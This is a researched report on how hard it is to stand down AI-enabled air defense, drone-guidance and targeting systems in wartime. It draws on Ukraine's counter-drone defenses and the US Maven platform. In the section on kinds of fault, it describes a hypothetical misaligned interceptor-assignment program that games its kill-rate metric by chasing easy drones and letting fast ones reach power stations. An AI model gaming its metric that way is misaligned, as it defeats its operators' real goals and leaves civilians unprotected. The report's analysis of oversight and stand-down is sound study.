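# Why a state at war cannot easily stand down AI-enabled defense and command systems

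## What these systems do and what it means to stand one down

Standing down a military system means taking all or some of its functions out of operational use. In peacetime, an army can stand down a suspect system for months while engineers look for the fault. A government at war is less able to do this. Suppose that during a run of nightly air attacks, officers tell a defense minister that the software directing the country's air defense may be faulty. They do not yet know how often it fails or why, and more drones will come that night whatever the minister decides.

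Ukraine is the country closest to this position. Its forces destroyed more than 8,000 Russian drones and missiles in October 2026, or roughly 260 a day, according to government figures reported in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. In September and October 2022 together, they shot down about 220 Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia now launches in large numbers. Ukraine meets attacks on this scale partly with AI-enabled systems, which are weapons, sensors and command systems in which software classifies, recommends or acts where a person would otherwise have to. The main functions of such software in war are now to help run air defense, guide drones, merge intelligence and recommend targets.

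### One drone, from detection to interception

Radar usually picks up an incoming drone first. The Saab 340 radar aircraft that Sweden gave Ukraine can track targets 300 to 400 kilometers away. Ground-based Giraffe radars reach up to 100 kilometers, but the curve of the Earth hides low-flying targets from ground-based radar. Microphones help detect the drones that radar misses. The American general James Hecker said in Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) that two Ukrainian engineers started by putting a microphone and a cell phone on a six-foot pole, and that there were now about 9,500 of these devices. The network, called Sky Fortress, had grown to about 14,000 sensors according to NATO's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026).

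Software handles nearly all of this stage. It detects the drone by its sound and triangulates its position, and a central computer sends the expected route to a gun crew's tablet. NATO relays reports that crews brought down 80 of 84 drones on one occasion, an impressive result that may not be typical.

Someone then has to decide which unit shoots, and around Kyiv this is still largely a human job. In The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026), a sergeant says a command post collects the information and issues orders to each group. His crew learns the drone's direction, altitude and distance, and may fire only within its own sector to avoid endangering civilians or friendly aircraft.

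Software is beginning to take over this step too. The makers of Ai-Petri, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare system, are testing a program in Kyiv, Odesa and Zaporizhia that assigns targets to the available weapons and sets jamming frequencies so that the defenders do not jam their own interceptors. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Developers of Ai-Petri electronic warfare system move away from hardware*, they distinguish systems that only display the battlefield from systems that issue commands, and they consider the second kind critically scarce in Ukraine. They are building one themselves, so they may be overstating the shortage. The distinction is still useful, because a commander can check a doubtful display by phoning the field, whereas a faulty command system may send its orders before anyone checks them.

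How much a person does in the interception itself depends on which weapon the drone happens to meet:

- A three-man crew with a heavy machine gun finds the drone with thermal imaging, and the gunner works out how far ahead of it to aim. He told The Kyiv Independent that he has about five seconds.
- The pilot of a Sting interceptor drone steers it toward the target by live video.
- With a newer interceptor that Ukraine has used in the Kharkiv region, the operator picks the target and orders the attack, and the software flies the drone there, identifies the target and strikes it. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* puts the automated share of the whole cycle at 95%, without explaining what it counted.
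- Twelve turrets in Kyiv carry .50-caliber machine guns that AI algorithms trigger, according to Infobae's *Ucrania incorpora armas robóticas con Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). They reach a little over a kilometer and need a favorable angle of approach. The Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, called them no panacea. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a study of a Ukrainian turret of this type, adds bad weather to the limitations and puts the price at $150,000.

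A drone that gets past all the defenses is called a leaker. "The software directing air defense" may mean the program that detects a drone by its sound, the one that assigns it for interception, or the one that fires at it. A minister who is told that this software is faulty has to find out which program is meant.

The newer interceptor also uses the second function, drone guidance. Terminal guidance is software that keeps a drone on a chosen target in the last part of its flight, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Attack drones at the front use it as well. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that their software recognizes targets in combat at an average of one kilometer, and at up to two in the best conditions. CSIS also estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three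 to four times more likely to succeed. Once jamming has cut the link, nobody can call the drone back, so an order to stand down this function has to reach the unit before launch.

### One ground target, from image to strike

The other two functions are easiest to see in the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on public demonstrations and on documents from Palantir, which builds the system. It describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows.

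A satellite or drone films a vehicle. Computer-vision software, which recognizes objects in images, labels the vehicle as a possible target and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst can confirm or reject the label. Meanwhile, in a step called intelligence fusion, the software platform puts the detection on a map together with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. An operator selects the target. In the next step, called target recommendation, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds.

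In principle, people check the label, select the target, choose the weapon and give the order. The demonstrations show that the buttons for these steps exist, but they are poor evidence of how long an analyst studies a yellow box when hundreds more are waiting. People could click at each step after careful review or almost none.

### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

The standard vocabulary for dividing work between crew and machine comes from Patriot, the American air and missile defense system. Patriot is decades old and its software follows rules engineers wrote in advance, so "automated" describes it better than "AI-enabled." But the question of who authorizes the shot is the same for Patriot as for AI-enabled systems.

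Patriot has two firing modes, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on such systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an engagement and does not fire until a person authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call the first mode management by consent and the second management by exception. The U.S. Army's *Field Manual No. 44-85* allows the operator to override any automatic engagement decision.

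According to the U.S. Army (2016) manual for Patriot, identification can be set to automatic or manual independently of the firing mode. The crew's checks take time. They usually begin with IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. If the aircraft stays unknown, the crew can look up its flight history or ask other sources, such as a radar aircraft.

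Ukraine's newer interceptors are, in effect, mostly semi-automatic. One, from the start-up MaXon, cannot yet launch itself, according to a press report reproduced in Low (2026), though another company, SkyFall, says it is testing automatic launch on radar detection. In a September 2026 trial of software from the Dutch company Intelic, a person made the final decision to launch. Intelic's chief executive said the process could have been fully autonomous and that a person flying manually is unlikely to hit a very fast target, according to Reuters reporting relayed in UA.News' *AI startup integrates various air defense systems into a single network*. His company sells the software, but the crews near Kyiv also report very fast targets, some of which cross a missile team's whole engagement area in 20 seconds.

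Ballistic missiles are the hardest case, because they leave a person too little time to authorize each shot. Two Iraqi missiles of the 2003 war had flight times of six to seven minutes and three to four minutes, according to the MIT slides. The crew has less time than that, because some of the flight is over before the battery's radar has a track, and the interceptor needs time to reach the meeting point. In the remaining time, the system has to classify the object, work out where it is going, and choose a launcher and a moment to fire. Hawley judges this process too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly.

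Missiles also come in groups. Russia fired about 39 at Kyiv in four waves on the night of October 18, 2026. Ihnat said in RBC-Ukraine's *Задержки с тревогой, дефицит Patriot и реактивные "шахеды" до Львова* that the usual warning from Ukraine's partners did not arrive before the first wave, possibly for technical reasons. A minister who required human consent for every shot would keep a workable defense against slow drones but lose much of the defense against ballistic missiles. For ballistic missiles, the human decision comes earlier, when a commander puts the battery in automatic mode.

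### Four meanings of standing down

An order to stand down a system can mean stopping it completely, restricting its authority, replacing one component or returning to manual work.

A full stop takes the whole system out of use, so its detections, proposals and shots end together. What happens next depends on the fallback, which is the people, older system or other AI that would take over the work.

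Restricting a system's authority leaves it running but narrows what it may do. A commander can move it from automatic to semi-automatic mode, or put the launchers on standby so that the software keeps tracking but cannot fire. The commander can also withdraw engagement authority, the right of a named command level to order or permit fire. This can come very close to a full stop. In 2003, Patriot units twice shot down friendly aircraft by mistake. After the second loss, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. The order was drastic, since Air Force doctrine treats self-defense as inherent in all rules of engagement. Permission would often have come too late against a ballistic missile, and in Hawley's judgment the order took Patriot "out of the fight".

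Replacement removes one part of a system and keeps the rest. In 2026 the Pentagon labeled the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove its language model, Claude, from products they used in Pentagon work. Maven was one of these products, and it stayed in service. The dispute was over contract terms rather than a malfunction.

When a system returns to manual work, people take over what the software did. One version is the old Soviet-style air defense, in which radar data went up to a command center, a colonel considered it, and an order came back down, often after the target had gone. Russian jamming and the number of threats overwhelmed this chain in early 2022, according to sUAS News' *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026). Today, the machine-gun crew outside Kyiv aims its own gun, but it knows where to look because a network of sensors and computers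 has found the drone. An order to "go manual" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the step at which the software stops.

Not everyone can order each of these, and some of the people who can bring one about do not answer to the minister.

| Form of standing down | Who can order it | Who outside the chain of command can force it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full stop | A commander, for subordinate units; the ministry, for the whole force | A supplier that ends its service, or an ally that ends a data feed |
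| Restriction of authority | The crew, one shot at a time; the commander who holds engagement authority | A supplier, through contract terms or technical limits |
| Replacement of one component | The ministry, through its contracts | A supplier that leaves |
| Return to manual work | The crew, where the equipment allows it; a commander, for a unit | A supplier or ally whose cut-off leaves no other way to do the work |

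Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the platform, in 2018 after employee protests, which forced the Pentagon to replace it. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards. Ukraine is similarly vulnerable because its helicopters, tactical aircraft and jet-powered interceptor drones use the satellite internet service Starlink. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Ihnat interview, air defense would become less effective if the United States limited how Starlink terminals work at high speed. Ukraine also relies on partners for warning of ballistic launches, so an ally could remove part of its defense without touching any Ukrainian equipment.

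### Two kinds of fault

"Faulty" can mean two things. An unreliable system pursues the intended task but sometimes gets it wrong. It may raise a false alarm by treating a harmless object as hostile, or miss a hostile object by treating it as harmless. The second Patriot loss of 2003 began with a false alarm. Patriot was doing its intended job, but radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

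Misalignment means that a system competently pursues something other than what its operators intend. The military example has to be invented. Developers might train an interceptor-assignment program to raise the percentage of drones shot down. The program could score well by sending every interceptor after slow, easy drones and letting the fast ones reach the power stations. Each assignment would look sensible and the percentage would rise, but the operators wanted the power stations protected.

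Some commanders worry about losing control of AI weapons. Robert Brovdi, who leads Ukraine's drone forces, has warned that uncontrolled AI development could lead to this in the future, as Censor.NET reported in *Ukraine is already successfully intercepting ’Shahed’ drones*. The documented wartime cases involve errors such as Patriot's, disputes such as the one over Claude, and cut-offs such as the American suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025. None involves a system proven to be misaligned. But armies publish little about how their systems fail, so the lack of a proven case is only modest evidence that there has been none.

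## What Ukraine's defense depends on

A minister who wants to switch off a doubtful AI system has to know what would stop working. In Ukraine, that depends on whether only the software is turned off or the whole weapon is withdrawn. An interceptor drone without its targeting software still has a camera, an explosive charge and a pilot. Losing the drone would hurt Ukraine's defense far more than losing the software, and people who discuss the country's AI defenses often confuse the two.

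Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defense AI Center (A1), argues that Ukraine depends on AI to survive. The Defense Ministry opened the center in March 2026 with British support. Its tasks include analyzing combat data, predicting enemy actions and developing autonomous systems, according to 24 Канал's *Міноборони робить ставку на ШІ у війні* (2026). In April, Tsvok told the Associated Press that AI is "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival." Russia has a larger army and more resources, so he argues that Ukraine has to make decisions faster and expose fewer soldiers. In LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026), he called AI an asymmetric answer to Russia's greater numbers.

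Tsvok's job is to get AI adopted, though. He also told AP that a tightly integrated battlefield could be three to five years away, so at least part of his claim is about a defense Ukraine does not have yet.

### The scale of the attack

Russia launched about 2,800 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2023. In the first seven months of 2026 it launched more than 41,500, or about 195 a day, according to the Ukrainian analyst Dmytro Zhmailo in Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026). Since late summer, Russia has switched much of the attack to jet-powered versions, some of which fly at about 600 kilometers per hour.

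*Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi counted about 530 jet-powered drones in August and warned that Russia could launch up to 6,500 in November. His forecast was probably too high. The General Staff's counts for 17 days of November average 166 a day. At that rate, the month's total would be about 5,000, still more than nine times the August number.

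The figures below come from Ukrainian leaders and the General Staff. "Stopped" covers drones defenders shot down and, at least in the late-November count, drones they jammed.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones launched | Share of jets stopped | Share of other drones stopped | Who gave the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | about 530 | – | – | Koretskyi |
| September | over 2,730 | about 55% | – | President Zelensky |
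| October | about 3,900 (implied) | 66% | 89% | General Staff |
| November 1–10 | 1,695 | 83% | 91% | General Staff |
| November 22–28 | 1,126 | 77% | 91% | General Staff |

The September numbers also reached the press through Myronyshena's report. For October, UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives 4,859 drones destroyed out of 6,473, along with the two rates. These figures are consistent only if about six in ten of the drones had jet engines. The November rows come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. Both November counts include Gerbera drones and Parody decoys among the "other" drones, so 91% is not purely a success rate against armed drones. Zelensky was a little less optimistic than his General Staff,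 telling the BBC in late November that Ukraine was intercepting about 70% of jet-powered drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026).

The available independent check on the official interception rate is weak. In *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, an anonymous analyst, Owl Insight (2026), counted 6,421 drones in November's night attacks and reported that 82% were shot down, which is close to the official figure. But the same tally lists at least 194 missiles shot down by Ukraine and at least 159 launched by Russia, so it deserves little weight.

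Interception rates can also stay high while more missiles and drones get through. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted 145 missiles and drones that Ukraine failed to intercept in February 2025 and 1,213 that October. In October 2026, Ukraine failed to destroy 1,614 Shahed-type drones, not counting missiles or other drones.

Near the front, Ukraine faces a second and larger stream of smaller drones. The General Staff reported that 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones, or 91%, were shot down between October 29 and November 4. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026), which took the numbers from the German outlet Hartpunkt, notes that they are not broken down by weapon. The main difficulty with all the official figures is that none of them separates the drones that AI helped to bring down from the rest, so a high interception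 rate is no evidence that AI produced it.

### Interceptor drones against Shaheds

Interceptor drones are small, fast drones that ram their targets or explode beside them. Zhmailo credits them with more than 33,000 kills in March 2026, and EuroZprávy.cz's *Co chrání ukrajinské nebe?* gives a similar number. Russia was launching only about 5,900 Shaheds a month, so most of the kills must have been smaller attack and reconnaissance drones that fly near the front. The figure covers all interceptors, whether or not they had any AI on board.

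The AI versions are recent. Ukraine's army began using interceptors on a large scale in August 2025, with human pilots and no AI. Varenikova, in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, a New York Times report from June 2026, describes a test of an AI model, the P1-Sun Long, by its maker SkyFall. The company had trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. The test went like this:

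1. The pilot launched the interceptor and steered it by remote control toward a replica Shahed.
2. The software spotted the replica long before the pilot could and put a green square around it on his screen.
3. The pilot flew closer until he could clearly see its outline, then ordered the software to follow it and let go of the controls.
4. Once the interceptor was close enough to hit, he pressed a button to order the final attack.

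With the AI off, the pilot has to find the Shahed and chase it himself by live video. SkyFall's pilots made nearly all their interceptions this way. The company told Varenikova that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted hits since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions. Even if "dozens" means 99 and "thousands" means only 2,000, AI helped with fewer than one in twenty. SkyFall sells AI interceptors, so it has little reason to understate their record.

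The Defense Ministry's much larger figure, 95%, comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defense minister at the time. Zelensky dismissed him in July after six months in office (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*). Fedorov was describing the automation of steps in a single interception by the product of one company, which Varenikova identifies as MaXon. Zhmailo then wrote in Defence24 that the Ukrainian Defence Forces in general were intercepting Shaheds autonomously because of this 95% automation. But the figure does not measure how many interceptions use the product, and SkyFall's numbers suggest that the share across the whole force was small in June.

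The previous winter showed roughly what happens without the drones themselves. Temperatures fell to -20°C, which weakens batteries, and fog and low cloud hid the targets. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, wrote in February that surface-to-air missiles were still the main and most effective means of air defense in bad weather, and that drones and aircraft helped in good weather. A pilot near Kostiantynivka, who estimated he had downed more than 60 Russian drones, told the Kyiv Independent that his unit received too few Sting interceptors (*Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense*, 2026). Those it did receive still had no last-mile targeting, or terminal guidance.

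Russian attacks left millions of people without light or heat that winter. Missile shortages contributed to this, as did the weather. The episode is still decent evidence that Ukraine depends on interceptor drones, but it is almost no evidence that Ukraine depends on AI, since this pilot's drones had no targeting software.

Other parts of the defense need little or no AI. A MiG-29 pilot interviewed in Радіо Свобода's *Чи витримає українська ППО тиск і удари російських ракет та дронів?* called fighter aircraft the first wall. He estimated that if 20 Shaheds enter an area that F-16s are covering, no more than 10 leave it, though this is a rule of thumb and may be biased in his colleagues' favor. Behind the fighters come machine-gun crews, soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles and jamming units. Private companies also take part. УНІАН's *Це не Дикий Захід*, which relays a BBC report, describes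 towers in the Kharkiv region with remote-controlled machine guns. A representative of the company that built them compared the work to playing on an Xbox. According to EuroZprávy.cz, the companies' operators include taxi drivers and mothers who trained for a few weeks, and they have dozens of kills.

Defense against ballistic missiles depends on the Patriot, an older, rule-based system. Ukraine shot down 20 of 58 missiles on ballistic trajectories in November 2025, according to a Radio Svoboda count that excludes one large attack for which the Air Force gave no breakdown. Zelensky blames the continuing weakness on a shortage of Patriot interceptor missiles, and more AI would do little to make up for that shortage.

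Dependence on AI has probably grown since June, however. The Stings available to one unit near Kyiv reach about 320 kilometers per hour, according to The Kyiv Independent, and the fastest Russian jets fly at almost twice that speed. A Sting cannot catch such a jet from behind. If it meets the jet head-on, the two close at more than 900 kilometers per hour and cover the last kilometer in about four seconds. Software that spots the target long before the pilot does helps much more in those four seconds than in a slow chase after a propeller-driven Shahed.

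Zhmailo estimated in late summer that interceptor drones were stopping only about 10% of the jets. By November, the whole defense was stopping around 80%. The first figure covers only interceptor drones, so the gap overstates the improvement, but the General Staff's rate for jets also rose after October. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) considers better-organized interceptor defenses the likely cause, but notes that Ukraine has not disclosed the cause. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who then headed Brave1, the government's defense-technology program, said in October that seven types of Ukrainian interceptor had already hit jets and that the government had ordered more than 1,000 high-speed models. He did not say how much of the flying their software does. If the software does most of the flying, SkyFall's figure of "dozens" is already out of date.

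### Terminal guidance under jamming

A drone pilot steers by video sent over a radio link. When a jammer blocks the link, the pilot loses the video and usually the drone. Zhmailo attributes most interceptor losses to this kind of jamming. With terminal guidance, the pilot needs the link only until he has marked the target.

Some versions also correct the pilot's aim. In SkyFall's tests, a pilot marked points near a moving van, and the software shifted the aim onto the van. The company was also testing whether the software could recognize people, using staff who walked around a clearing pretending to be Russians. The software locked onto one of them and waited for the pilot to order an attack or a withdrawal.

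The best available estimate, from CSIS, is that this software makes a drone strike three to four times as likely to succeed. A unit whose drones use it would therefore lose two-thirds to three-quarters of its hits if the software were switched off. To get those hits back, it would need three or four times as many drones, and pilots to fly them. The loss would be severe for that unit but smaller for the whole army, because many drones do not have the software. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that pilots were still flying most drones in June 2026.

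Engineers can also get around jamming without AI. Zhmailo mentions radio links that use several frequencies, so that a jammer has to block more than one. Engineers can also replace the radio link with a fiber-optic cable that the drone unwinds behind it. A jammer cannot block the signal in the cable, though the drone has to carry the spool. Koretskyi said that Russia was using "tens of thousands" of small fiber-optic first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera. These options would soften the loss of terminal guidance if Ukraine had the equipment in stock, but they would not help a unit ordered to switch off its software the same day.

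### Ground robots

Zelensky has said that land drones supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, or over 200 a day. According to AP, the missions included medical evacuations, supply runs and direct combat, and one attack succeeded without any human soldiers on the Ukrainian side.

This figure counts missions by vehicles with nobody on board, which a person can drive remotely, so it does not measure the use of AI. Zelensky did not say how many missions used software to drive or choose a target. If only the AI were switched off, most supply runs could probably continue by remote control. If the robots were withdrawn too, soldiers would have to carry the ammunition and the wounded through areas that Russian drones watch constantly, and Ukraine is using robots partly because it is short of soldiers.

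Some ground robots armed with machine guns use AI to spot FPV drones quickly, Varenikova reports. FPV drones are small and fast, so a remote gunner who had to find them on a screen would miss some that the software would catch. No one has published a success rate for these guns with or without the AI.

### Software that merges the picture

Ukraine's defense probably depends most on detection, which gets less attention than interceptor drones. Its air defense relies on a program called Sky Map. The program combines radar, thousands of sensors, video and AI to detect threats and help direct the defense, according to a BBC report relayed by УНІАН. EuroZprávy.cz adds that the United States also uses Sky Map to protect one of its bases in the Middle East.

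AI is only one part of such a system. Radar can measure an object's position without machine learning, and ordinary software can draw its track on a map. With the AI off, Sky Map could presumably still show radar tracks, and officers could sort out duplicates and decoys by hand. It is unclear how well they would manage at 273 drones a day. The BBC's account does not specify which of the program's tasks the AI performs.

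The microphones are easier to assess because the AI's job is to recognize drones by their sound. *Ukrajina mení pravidlá leteckej obrany*, a July 2025 article in the Slovak newspaper Pravda, reported that Ukraine was tracking 20% of all air targets over the country by sound alone. The figure comes from UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, so it is not independent. Besides Sky Fortress, the article describes a smaller network, Zvook, which covers about 5% of the country. Engineers trained the acoustic software on large sets of recordings, and its accuracy reportedly fell by only 3% when Russia changed how its drones sounded.

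If the recognition software were switched off, the microphones would still send sound, but nothing would interpret it. People could listen instead, but each shift would need 1,400 listeners even if one person could follow ten of Sky Fortress's 14,000 sensors at a time. Radar would not make up for the loss either, since UNITED24 Media describes Ukraine's radar coverage as far from complete. Even with all of these sensors working, a lone Shahed flew about 1,000 kilometers from the Russian border in January 2026 and reached Kyiv well before any siren sounded.

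The 20% figure may now be too high because it dates from before the surge of jets, some of which fly at five to six kilometers. Soldiers near Kyiv told The Kyiv Independent that by the time they hear a jet, it can be almost overhead. Microphones farther out could still give warning, but probably less than for a slow drone with a loud propeller engine.

Delta, the shared digital map on which Ukrainian units post enemy positions and drone footage, would be less affected by the loss of AI. Soldiers could still report what they see, and analysts could label vehicles in the footage themselves, though they would label fewer, and later.

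Ukraine also uses AI tools in its command systems, some of them to help plan operations and analyze data on Russian missile attacks. The American company Palantir is one of the suppliers. Staff officers did this work before and could do it again, but more slowly. Tsvok told Hunder that the goal is a single operating system that would use data from the whole 1,200-kilometer front to recommend decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command.

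Such a system would make Tsvok's claim about survival much more accurate, and standing down much harder. Today a minister could switch off sound recognition and leave the interceptors running. If everything ran through one system, a fault in one part could affect recommendations everywhere, and the minister might be unable to switch off any part separately. Foreign companies are helping to build the next generation of these tools. Ukraine is letting up to 12 British defense firms train AI on its combat footage inside a protected platform (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

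### Russia's progress as a reason to keep going

The Kyiv Independent reported in February 2026 that Russian drones had more automated guidance than the interceptors used against them. Much of that guidance is old technology. A Shahed can keep flying toward coordinates its crew entered before launch, even if jamming cuts every link. But the pilot near Kostiantynivka said the reconnaissance drones in his sector had also become more autonomous and could now dodge automatically. Soldiers around Kyiv have described attack drones that change course when an interceptor approaches.

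Part of the development is toward remote control rather than autonomy. Some newer versions of the Geran, Russia's name for its Shahed-type drones, carry cameras and radios that let an operator watch live video and redirect the drone in flight. Observers on the ground may be unable to tell whether software or a person is making a drone dodge, so reports of Russian autonomy based on such sightings deserve some caution.

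Russian sources have claimed that a new reconnaissance drone, the ZALA Z-61, evaded sixteen Ukrainian interceptors, and they published a video as proof. Defence24 thinks the video probably combines footage of several drones at different places and times. The clips usually end just as the interceptor arrives, so some of the apparent evasions may have been hits.

AI may matter more in how Russia plans its attacks. A senior Ukrainian air defense commander told Reuters in April that he was concerned about Russia's increasing use of AI to plan drone and missile strikes on cities, which could greatly shorten the time needed to plan each strike. An air defense officer near Kyiv believes that the Russians study which drones get through and reuse their routes in the next mass attack. AI could speed up this work, though he did not say that the Russians use it for that.

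Ukrainian officials treat this as a race. Tsvok expects a "war of operating systems" within three to five years if the fighting continues, in which the side that has more data and understands it better will have the advantage. He told Hunder that the question is how quickly Ukraine builds its own solutions. The nearest Russian equivalent is advertising that periodically presents new drones as resistant to Ukrainian interceptors, so Ukraine's progress has become a reason for Russia to field its next model. Zelensky has warned that weapons are evolving faster than people's ability to protect themselves from them, and his government is still looking for anything that will stop more Shaheds.

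The AI race with Russia is a good reason to keep developing AI, but a weaker reason to keep a particular suspect system in service. Russian progress makes it more dangerous to have no working defense, but it does not make a faulty program work better, and a program that keeps sending interceptors to the wrong place helps Russia.

The pace of change is a reason to avoid a long stand-down, though. The head of one brigade's electronic-warfare unit told The Kyiv Independent that Russian drone signals change every three to six months, and that equipment bought a year ago may already work less well. If recognition software faces similar changes, the training data of a system withdrawn for six months would be out of date when it returned. A minister would have to take the retraining into account when deciding whether to withdraw it.

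### What would stop working

The table ranks the functions by how much of each would stop if the AI were switched off but the drones, radars, guns and radios kept running. The order is a judgment from incomplete evidence, and the position of the merged air picture is the least certain.

| Function | What would stop with the AI off | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing drones by sound | Nearly all of it; in mid-2025 this was the only tracking for a reported 20% of air targets | Radar with gaps in its coverage, and people watching and listening |
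| Terminal guidance | Two-thirds to three-quarters of hits by the drones that use it, if CSIS's estimate is right | Pilots flying by video, and fiber-optic drones where units have them |
| Merging the air picture | Automatic sorting of reports from thousands of sensors; nobody has published the AI's share | Radar tracks on a map, with officers sorting them by hand |
| AI-run guns on turrets and ground robots | Automatic firing and fast spotting of small drones | Remote gunners, who react more slowly |
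| Interceptor drones against Shaheds | Fewer than one in twenty interceptions on SkyFall's June 2026 numbers; probably more now, against jets | Pilots, in good weather |
| Battlefield maps and planning tools | Speed, and some of the labeling of footage | Analysts and staff officers |
| Ground robots for supply and evacuation | Probably very little | Remote drivers |

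## How far US and NATO command staffs depend on the Maven Smart System

Ukraine uses many separate AI programs, so its Defense Ministry could switch off one and keep the others. The US military, by contrast, has put target detection, the shared map, the choice of weapons and a growing amount of office work into a single platform, the Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about it, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command uses it. The 11 combatant commands are the headquarters that run American operations, each responsible for a region or a function such as transport. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

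Most of the figures Pentagon officials give for Maven count users or targets struck, which doesn't show what a staff could still do with Maven switched off. The officials are enthusiastic about the system. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, called the result "magic on the battlefield" at a conference in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

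### From data to a strike order

In more detail than the earlier outline, a strike goes through Maven roughly like this:

1. The platform takes in data. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, connected 179 sources to it in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, which CSIS relays. The number has since grown.
2. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the military may not strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.
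3. An analyst checks a box and nominates the target, which means proposing it for attack. Stanley described turning an object on the screen into a detection, ready for this step, as three mouse clicks in a public demonstration, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* covers.
4. The recommendation algorithm, called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, proposes a munition as well as the aircraft or other weapon to deliver it.
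5. The platform sends the request up the chain of command, and an officer approves or rejects it.
6. The order goes to the unit that will fire. Afterwards, analysts examine images of the damage and can store their assessment in the same system.

Only the second and fourth steps clearly need AI. A staff that stood down just the AI would keep the map, the data feeds and the digital route for approvals, and these may account for much of the time Maven saves. Software can connect databases without machine learning, and Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said in March 2026 that staffs used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Sometimes they carried printouts from one terminal to another.

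An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), however, told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that large language models had made it a further five times faster. The NGA produced computer-vision models for Maven, so its staff had some reason to think highly of them. A trial with the models off and the platform on would show how much of the speed comes from the models, but the Pentagon has not published one.

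### Palantir's platform and the models inside it

Many of the models that run inside Palantir's platform come from other companies or government agencies, and the distinction between model and platform matters when something goes wrong.

If yellow boxes start to appear around buses, the fault is probably in a vision model, which engineers can replace while the staff keeps using everything else. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports a similar case in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. Soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. The corps and its suppliers worked in 90-day cycles tied to exercises. At least 21 companies took part, and a contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped suppliers.

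Language models have been harder to replace. Maven connects to them through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Staff can use them to ask questions about documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft courses of action. Few companies had models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Maven relied on a single model, Anthropic's Claude. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using a few others. The department faced this problem in 2026, when it ordered Claude's removal.

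A fault in the platform itself would be worse. If Maven plotted a friendly artillery unit a kilometer from its real position, a better vision model would not help, and the staff would have no second platform to switch to. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated. The Pentagon may therefore need Palantir's engineers to diagnose a fault, even in a system it owns.

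### From drone video to 100,000 users

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up the team and put Cukor in charge. After Palantir took over from Google, the 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the platform through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which started with simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. According to Tom's Hardware, the military also used Maven during the 2021 Kabul airlift and, from 2022, to give Ukraine the coordinates of Russian targets.

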